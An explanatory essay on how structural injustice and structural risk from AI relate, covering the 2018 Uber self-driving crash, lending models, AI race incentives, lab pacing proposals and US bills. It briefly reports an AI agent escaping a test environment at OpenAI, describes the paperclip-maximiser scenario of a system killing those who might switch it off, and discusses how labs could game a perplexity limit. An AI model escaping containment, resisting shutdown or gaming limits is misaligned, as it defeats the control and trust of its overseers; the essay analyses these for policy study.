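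Criminal law has a more precise vocabulary for degrees of fault. Krueger's post includes a slide on them, adapted from the researcher Henry Ashton. The table uses the levels in the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, and adds blameless accidents at the end.

| Level of fault | The person's state of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | She wants the harm | A manager releases a model so that it will attack a rival's computers |
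| **Knowledge** | She is practically certain of the harm but wants something else | She wants sales, and knows the model will almost certainly disrupt hospitals |
| **Recklessness** | She knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it | Her engineers warn of a serious danger, and she releases the model anyway |
| **Negligence** | She is unaware of such a risk but should have known | She never ordered the usual tests |
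| **Accident** | She took reasonable care | Thorough tests missed a rare fault |

Krueger's "known side-effect" could count as knowledge or recklessness, depending on how likely the harm was. The scale also shows that a disaster can be structural and still be somebody's fault. Calling it structural means that other people in the same position would probably have taken the same risk, and they could all be reckless for taking it.

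The scale is harder to apply to a large company than to one manager. An engineer may know about a fault without knowing the release date, while a manager knows the date and has never heard of the fault. Each may be less than reckless, even though the company has all the information needed to see the danger.

### "The race made us do it"

A manager who ignored her engineers' warnings might say that competition left her no choice. Her claim matters to whether she is at fault, because a person is reckless only if the risk they took was unjustifiable.

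She may mean that a rival would have caused the disaster anyway. Alice could say the same about Helen's fire, and it would not clear her of blame. The claim may also be false. In the earlier example of two labs, the chance of disaster is 40% if both go fast and 20% if only one does. A lab that slows down alone therefore halves the danger, while its own expected payoff falls from 3 to 0.8. If the disaster would kill a million people, slowing down would save 200,000 lives on average. A selfish lab would race to avoid losing 2.2, but that loss is a poor excuse for racing.

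She may instead mean that caution would harm her company too much. Young took this argument seriously when factory owners made it. Many small suppliers are close to bankruptcy, and one that raised wages alone might lose orders and have to dismiss workers. The big clothing brands have a weaker excuse because they usually make large profits. A leading AI lab is more like a brand than a small supplier. It could lose customers and staff by slowing down, but a short delay is unlikely to bankrupt it.

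A careful lab can make a better argument, that the world is safer with it in the race than without it. This is a justification rather than an excuse, since the lab claims to have done nothing wrong. The argument could be correct, but every lab has a motive to believe it. Outsiders should ask whether the lab takes more care than its rivals, and whether its progress speeds them up.

Young's work suggests another way to test a company's excuse that competition pressures it to cut corners. Governments often defend minimum labour standards by arguing that they protect decent employers from losing business to unscrupulous ones. A company that sincerely regrets the pressure to cut corners should want similar rules for its own industry. If it lobbies against any rule that would also bind its rivals, it helps maintain the pressure it complains about, and its excuse becomes much weaker.

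### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own self-driving software, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors first detected Herzberg.

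| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| **5.2** | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| **4.2 to 2.7** | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
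| **1.5** | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's path, so it began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| **0.2** | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car was still going 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

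Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car slowed gently, and Uber relied on the person at the wheel to intervene.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

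Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing before the investigation ended, attributed the disabled brakes to the engineers' fear of looking worse than their rivals. They said the engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The two explanations are compatible, since a car that brakes for no reason is both dangerous and embarrassing. The brakes were only part of the problem, because Uber's software had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it detected any danger.

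Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

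Uber had done little to guard against this. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Competition does not easily explain removing the second employee, because General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two per car, according to Fortune (2019).

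The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's job is to prevent accidents, and it does not assign legal blame. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, nevertheless called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

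Only Vasquez, the backup driver and the last link in the chain of causes, went to court. A local prosecutor declined to charge Uber, according to the news site techyes (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

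The liability model shows that Vasquez had a simple job and did not do it, which a purely structural account could hide. Under this model, a company can also be liable, so the search for fault need not end with her. Uber trained its drivers with motorised dummies that imitated people crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. Uber therefore knew about a danger that its software was not designed to handle. A prosecutor might have used this to argue that the company was negligent or even reckless, but no criminal court considered that argument.

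Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test gives different results for this death and for the risk of such a death. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had watched the road, so her death depended heavily on one person. But Uber employed 254 test drivers in Tempe alone, and its occasional checks had found that others used their phones too. Replacing Vasquez would have done little to reduce the chance that one of Uber's cars would eventually kill somebody.

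A structural account can also make the pressure on Uber look stronger than it was. When the company resumed testing nine months later, it had put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before impact. Testing was now more limited, to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, but the changes show that Uber had safer options while its rivals were still competing with it.

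Young's model would extend responsibility to people whom neither prosecutors nor Uber's engineers had to consider. Arizona let companies test on public roads without first reviewing their safety plans, and the federal government had set no safety standards for self-driving software. The median in Tempe had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although there were signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other.

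Herzberg had no home address. Young would probably have asked whether people without homes or cars are more exposed to fast roads and to the companies that test vehicles there. The investigators could not find out how Herzberg had reached the middle of the road, so nobody can say whether poverty was part of the reason she was there. After her death, the city added more signs and replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, but the investigators did not record a nearer crosswalk among the changes.

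## What would each approach change?

Uber and the city of Tempe both made changes after Elaine Herzberg's death, but none that investigators recorded gave pedestrians a nearer place to cross or made other companies more careful. Someone worried about structural injustice would probably start by adding a nearer crossing and giving people without cars more say over the roads they use. If the concern were structural risk, they would want a rule for every company that tests self-driving cars in Arizona, so that none could gain an advantage by taking fewer precautions.

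### More money and more say

The simplest remedy for structural injustice is redistribution, such as the housing vouchers that might have helped Sandy. But if ten families compete for eight flats, giving each family $200 a month still leaves two without a home, and landlords may raise the rent. For vouchers to work for everyone, the city also has to let people build more homes.

Governments can also change the rules that put people in a weak position. In England, the Tenant Fees Act 2019 limits most deposits to five weeks' rent, less than half of what Sandy's landlord wanted. This costs the state little, but landlords may respond by choosing tenants more cautiously, which would hurt people with patchy work records.

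Another approach is to let the people affected make the decisions. From 1989, residents of Porto Alegre in Brazil met in neighbourhood assemblies to decide how the city should spend part of its budget, and many other Brazilian cities adopted the practice. In 2014, the economist Sónia Gonçalves found that cities that adopted it spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation and had fewer infant deaths. If patients had helped choose the target for the hospital software, they might have asked why it predicted cost. But a single mother who commutes for three hours a day has little time to participate.

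People with little power as individuals can organise. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring screenwriters to use it. They had a strong union and skills that the studios needed. Workers who label data for AI companies are easier to replace and often spread across different countries, so they would find it much harder to strike.

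Lin and Chen argue that the best choice may sometimes be to build nothing. But if one company declines, another may take its place. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, but American police could still buy it from firms such as Clearview AI. A 2019 San Francisco law was more effective within the city because it barred city police from using the technology, whoever sold it.

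### Changing the algorithm or the penalty

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) uses a mathematical model of mortgage lending to compare changing an algorithm with changing what happens to people after its decision. Each applicant has some probability of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose probability is above a threshold. Borrowers who pay on time build up credit and wealth, which makes them more likely to pay on time again, while those who pay late become less likely to pay on time in the future. If the lender rejects an applicant, her probability doesn't change.

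Suppose an on-time payment raises a borrower's probability by 5 percentage points and a late one lowers it by 10. A borrower who starts at 80% gains 2 points on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10), while one who starts at 70% gains only half a point. The table shows each borrower's expected probability after one round.

| Policy | Better-off borrower | Worse-off borrower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lend to both** | 82% | 70.5% | 11.5 points |
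| **Lend only to the better-off borrower** | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| **Lend to neither** | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| **Lend to both and cut the late penalty to 7.5 points** | 82.5% | 71.25% | 11.25 points |
| **Lend to both and cut the penalty to 5 points for the worse-off borrower only** | 82% | 72% | 10 points |

No threshold narrows the original gap of 10 points. Lending to neither borrower stops the gap from growing, but only by denying one a gain without helping the other. Zhang and Hosoi prove a more general result. They assume that, for any repayment probability, the share of people above it is at least as large in the advantaged group as in the disadvantaged group, and that nobody reaches 0% or 100% in that round. Under these assumptions, no single threshold for both groups lets the disadvantaged group's average catch up. Without outside help, every borrower eventually either becomes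 certain to repay or falls to the threshold or below, where she tends to stay.

The last two rows of the table show what Zhang and Hosoi call structural interventions, because they change the consequences of a decision and not just the decision. In the model, officials with limited resources can either cut the penalty a little for everyone or cut it twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. The targeted cut produces a larger combined gain in this example, 4 points rather than 3.75, because a smaller penalty most helps people who often pay late.

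This helps to explain the most surprising result of Zhang and Hosoi's simulations, which followed samples of 1,000 people over 20 rounds and varied how much officials cared about equality compared with total gains. Officials who cared mainly about total gains often did best by helping only the disadvantaged group. Those who cared mainly about equality could often achieve it through the threshold alone, by making the advantaged group worse off. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and Zhang and Hosoi treat it as a reason not to aim at equality alone. The recommendations also depended on where people started, and a large cut for everyone could work better if both groups were already likely to pay and were close together.

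Zhang and Hosoi then used repayment records from earlier loans to estimate the risk of late payment for people who applied for mortgages in Massachusetts in 2021. The estimates for white and Black applicants met the condition for their proof, so no threshold would have closed the gap. If a late payment hurt a borrower less than an on-time payment helped her, both groups ended up certain to pay on time, even without intervention. If it hurt her more, and officials could sharply reduce the penalty for late payment, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone.

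These results illustrate the method but are weak evidence for any particular policy. The estimates used only four facts about each loan and left out credit scores, and one late mortgage payment often has mild consequences. The model also has no lender who might charge more interest to cover the cost of leniency. Zhang and Hosoi think the model may suit renters better, since a landlord can start eviction proceedings over one missed payment. They suggest reducing the effect of a late payment on credit scores and letting more borrowers postpone payments in a crisis, as many Americans did during the Covid-19 pandemic. They admit that bigger changes, such as replacing private debt markets, are difficult to model.

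### Making caution pay

A smaller penalty for late payment can keep one bad month from ruining a borrower. Safety researchers usually want larger penalties, so that a lab loses by rushing. In the earlier example of two labs, each gains 2.2 by going fast, whatever its rival does. A fine of more than 2.2 for going fast would end the race without requiring either lab to trust the other.

The fine works only if inspectors can tell which labs are going fast. If they catch half the labs that break the rule, the fine has to exceed 4.4. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 22, more than twice the value of the prize, and a lab might be unable to pay it. Verification is therefore as important as the rule. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how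 a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others, which gives it a reason to take care even where regulators have written no rule. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a lab is worth 10 and could cause damage of 1,000, it stands to lose at most a hundredth of that damage in a lawsuit. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he wants both liability and regulation. He thinks companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI law. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

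A national law doesn't bind foreign competitors. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of AI technology. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group he writes for, recommends that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

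They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. The effect of an American slowdown also depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The two-lab example leaves this out because each lab in it sets its own speed.

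### What six weeks bought

Anthropic has already tried slowing down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's account of the delay. The company put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. (Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model.) Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

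The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because it assumes that only pretraining stops, so Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods with the models they have. For instance, if the postponed model would have made research 6% faster, 42 days without it would set research back by about two and a half days.

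Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may have to sell its next model six weeks later than planned, which could lose it customers, while its research falls only a few days behind. But Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies, which makes the sacrifice sound larger than it probably is in the race to build dangerous capabilities.

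The estimate also leaves out most of what the delay was meant to achieve. Better security could prevent a theft that would speed up a rival, and six weeks of alignment work could make the next model safer even if it arrived at nearly the same time. Rivals might copy the delay, as Amodei hopes, or use it to win customers. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would have its own effects.

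Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the resulting delay if companies kept each wait in place as AI took over more of its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
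|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay can be longer than the wait because each model arrives late and then contributes late to the model after it. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent confirmation. They point out that researchers can use the previous model while they wait, and that it is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

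### A shared limit

OpenAI has also slowed down alone. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

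They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it had to pick from four equally likely ones. Lower scores are better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

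Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It describes a model after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would miss those later gains and encourage labs to rely on them more. It would also be easy to game.

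In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming, in which a company builds a model that never produces the letter Z. Even if the model was otherwise capable, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice this, but subtler tricks could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. The hospital software's reliance on cost was a similar weakness.

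A limit could also backfire if labs kept discovering better training methods without using them, because they could then advance very quickly once the limit lapsed or one of them broke it. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party judged whether labs were obeying it, since a temporary delay gives people time to prepare.

The OpenAI proposal does not yet have such a judge. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that cheated. The labs might all be willing to sign a binding agreement, but so far nobody has offered them one.

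### Bills before Congress

A law could provide the judge and the penalty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before the US Congress as of 4 December, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would control releases most tightly, by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.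 But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The White House is moving faster than Congress on external safety audits. Its task force on superintelligence has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors.

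Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that blocking dangerous models will be enough. He compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe. Regulators under pressure to let progress continue might therefore approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before, now with official approval.

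### When one remedy undermines the other

Shared limits could slow the race but also protect the companies that are winning it. If three leading labs agreed not to train better models for a year, none would have to fear that another would overtake it, and each could keep its prices up. To customers, this would resemble what RealPage's accusers say it arranged for landlords. The labs would have a much better reason for their agreement, but they would also profit from it, so they should not write its terms alone.

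The cost of following rules can also keep new companies out. A $50 million audit would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion a year, but 10% if it earns $500 million. State laws such as California's SB 53 are meant to avoid this by applying many of their duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. According to the website Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them the higher compliance costs.

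OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman proposed their limits, also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Companies can increase competition by publishing model weights, which anyone can then use or adapt. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign.

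Spreading capabilities in this way makes a race harder to stop. If each of three labs has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, there is an 86% chance that all three will keep it. With twenty labs, the chance falls to 36%. Developers also can't take back published weights that later turn out to be dangerous. But open models let outside researchers look for bias without asking a company's permission, and let poorer institutions adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect.

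Export controls create a similar conflict between countries. They may preserve the time that safety researchers want, but broad controls also leave poorer countries dependent on a few rich ones for the technology.

The conflict is less severe when a remedy shares out money or authority instead of the ability to build the most powerful models. Governments could tax the leading labs and spend the money on housing or medicine. They could also give workers, patients and people from poorer countries seats on the body that sets the limits. Neither change would add another competitor building these models. But the tax would leave the labs in control of the technology, and the seats would matter only if the people in them could outvote the companies or refuse to approve a model.

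### Inspectors, lawsuits and letters

Independent oversight would help with both problems. Obermeyer and colleagues needed unusual access to trace the bias in the hospital software. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access to an AI company as its employees, so they can check whether its safety practices work as described. Inspectors with this access could look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, but they would have to be asked to do both, because a team that tests whether a model can help build weapons has no particular reason to compare how sick Black and white patients are.

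Who pays the inspectors also matters. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. AI companies that hire their own auditors could likewise choose lenient ones. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on company fees, but they could still face political pressure.

Liability gives people outside a company some power over it. A rejected loan applicant or an injured pedestrian can sue without a seat on any board, and renters have won large settlements by suing landlords who used RealPage's software. But a rule like Amodei's, which requires companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, would not cover every structural injustice. The makers of the hospital software could have argued that predicting cost was standard practice. Strict liability would remove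 that defence, although patients would still have to show that the software had harmed them.

State laws can also serve both purposes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that Congress override state safety laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and that states stay free to regulate areas like child safety and consumer protection. A broader override could remove protections against present harms in exchange for rules about future ones.

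Even collective organising, which Young recommended to tenants and garment workers, has become a remedy for racing. In 2026 more than 1,100 workers at AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help slow the technology's development. They are much richer than the workers Young had in mind, but individually they also have little control over an industry that depends on their work. Like the screenwriters, they have influence because their employers still need them, though that influence may shrink as AI does more of the research.

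## Have attempts to combine the two ideas worked?

The first attempt came in the same year as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) complained that AI ethicists mostly looked for a faulty algorithm to fix or a company to hold accountable. Their example was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to aim political messages at particular voters. Regulators concentrated on how the firm had obtained the data, so a campaign that obtained similar data lawfully could still target voters in the same way.

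### A forecast of the maize harvest

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues, who worked at the London climate-data company Cervest, use food supply as their main example. Suppose an AI platform predicts that the maize harvest will fall by 20% in five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. The loss would be only 2% of world supply, but once the forecast is known, prices could jump and growers could hold back their crop to sell later. Governments might ban exports, as large maize producers did in 2008, and a powerful country might even seize a weaker neighbour's farmland. The roughly 820 million people who already struggled to get enough food would suffer most.

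The example has elements of both ideas. Each grower who holds back maize is acting sensibly, but together they cause a worse shortage than the bad harvest alone would. The people who go hungry are mostly poor, while richer buyers can pay for private climate forecasts and protect themselves.

The remedies are less convincing. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest that the platform share its forecast only with suitable organisations and under agreed conditions. That would give a lot of power to whoever chose the organisations. Secrecy could also make the shortage worse, because farmers elsewhere could plant more maize with five years' warning. The paper also recommends liability laws, although it argues that nobody could be held accountable for harms of this kind.

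The paper lists inequality among possible bad effects, alongside price rises and conflict over land, but does not discuss Young or explain when an inequality is unjust. It therefore presented structural risk to ethicists without connecting it to structural injustice.

### Many small harms and one shock

The most developed attempt is by Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who told the story of Mandy and the fair loan. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the "decisive" type, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips, takes over the world's factories and kills anyone who might switch it off. In the "accumulative" type, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent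 collapse.

Kasirzadeh describes the process in four steps. First, AI causes a local disturbance, such as a flood of faked videos. The effects then spread to other parts of society, perhaps because voters who cannot tell which videos are genuine stop believing officials. Feedback makes the trouble worse, as when a government might respond to public resistance with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance. Eventually society passes a threshold beyond which a modest shock can cause a sudden breakdown.

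The order of events matters. Suppose a country can cope with a power cut of up to ten days. If people stop trusting official instructions, it can cope for only eight. If many households have also lost their savings, it can cope for only five. A six-day power cut would then cause a breakdown, although the country could have coped with it a few years earlier.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and faked evidence is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot cooperate to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and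 regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it starts** | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do local harm |
| **How it spreads** | Quickly, into almost everything | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| **How it grows** | The system keeps gaining power | Separate harms make one another worse |
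| **What Kasirzadeh recommends** | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Many regulators who watch different sectors and share data |

This account ends in a collapse, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence without any shock. It also differs from the usual models of an AI race because the harms could build up even if nobody were competing.

### Would society recover?

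One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh needs a further argument to show that the survivors of a global collapse could never rebuild.

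Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact, so the account would be useless for preventing them. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complicated, and recommends computer simulations and better monitoring. But a model that matches the world's complexity can still be wrong, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers do not yet know where the thresholds are or how to calculate the combined risk. Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to think an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one. This is a modest claim, because the likelihood of a decisive catastrophe is disputed.

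Financial crises can help somewhat with measurement. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses them in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Before 2008 banks held less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules even as the whole system became fragile. Central banks now run stress tests to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might check whether a city's hospitals could keep working if their software failed for a week.

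Vredenburgh also identifies a problem for cautious regulators. Suppose each of 1,000 uses of AI adds an independent 0.01% chance of disaster, and a regulator intervenes only when the chance exceeds 1%. A regulator that judged each use separately would allow all of them, although their combined chance of disaster would be about 9.5%. If it judged them together, it would intervene. The general advice to take precautions against serious harm does not settle whether regulators should judge the uses separately or together.

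Even if Kasirzadeh is right, the account may offer ethicists less than they want, because it links social harms to catastrophe only through their effects on society's resilience. When hospital software passes over sick Black patients, the patients may suffer badly without a global collapse becoming any more likely. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm could contribute to a collapse, and does not deny that these harms matter for other reasons. But a safety researcher who cared about discrimination only because it might weaken society would lose interest in it if society turned out to be more resilient than expected.

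Other researchers have adopted the idea selectively. Grey and Segerie divide systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. Under accumulative risks, they have headings for the erosion of knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, value lock-in and growing dependence on AI, but none for discrimination. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's account to argue that safety researchers should study workers' declining share of prosperity, since it could increase polarisation and end in catastrophe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies "accumulative" to harms that build up through repeated conversations with chatbots. Its definition does not require a final collapse, so the word is already acquiring more than one meaning.

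### One field for every harm

A different approach is to redefine AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as safety research. Many researchers say they already accept something like this, but in practice they often reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems, or treat safety as a branch of engineering.

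Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of AI safety would best explain what safety projects have in common, and which would do most to reduce harm. They think a definition based on catastrophe fails on both counts. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training text contained both. Much safety research also consists of experiments on current systems, and the methods work the same way whether the harm is large or small. Limiting the field to catastrophe would exclude research on smaller harms before anyone had compared its value with that of other safety research.

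If their definition were adopted, researchers who study bias would publish in the same places as those who study catastrophes, AI companies would no longer have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders would consider proposals that didn't mention catastrophe. The study of the hospital software would plainly count as safety research.

Only part of structural injustice would fit this definition, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm. They also treat justice for people harmed by AI as a separate goal. Research on how to get more sick Black patients into the hospital programme would therefore count as safety research, while research on who has the right to decide what the software predicts might not. Young thought that exposure to domination can be unjust even if the powerful never use their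 power, so the definition may leave out something she considered essential.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one project to belong to several fields, so ethicists could keep asking these questions under another name. But if a company merged its ethics team into its safety team, somebody would have to make sure the merged team still worked on the questions that don't concern harm.

### Would a broad definition blur priorities?

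Some safety researchers worry that a field responsible for addressing every harm would neglect the worst ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work, though they suspect it does not.

Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 lives by correcting hospital software, and another would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million. The second would save 8,000 lives on average, so anyone who ranked projects by expected lives saved would choose it, even under the broad definition. The broad definition therefore need not weaken research on catastrophes, and it might not bring ethicists the extra money some hoped for. However, the calculation depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can estimate reliably, and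 it leaves out the injustice to the patients in the first project.

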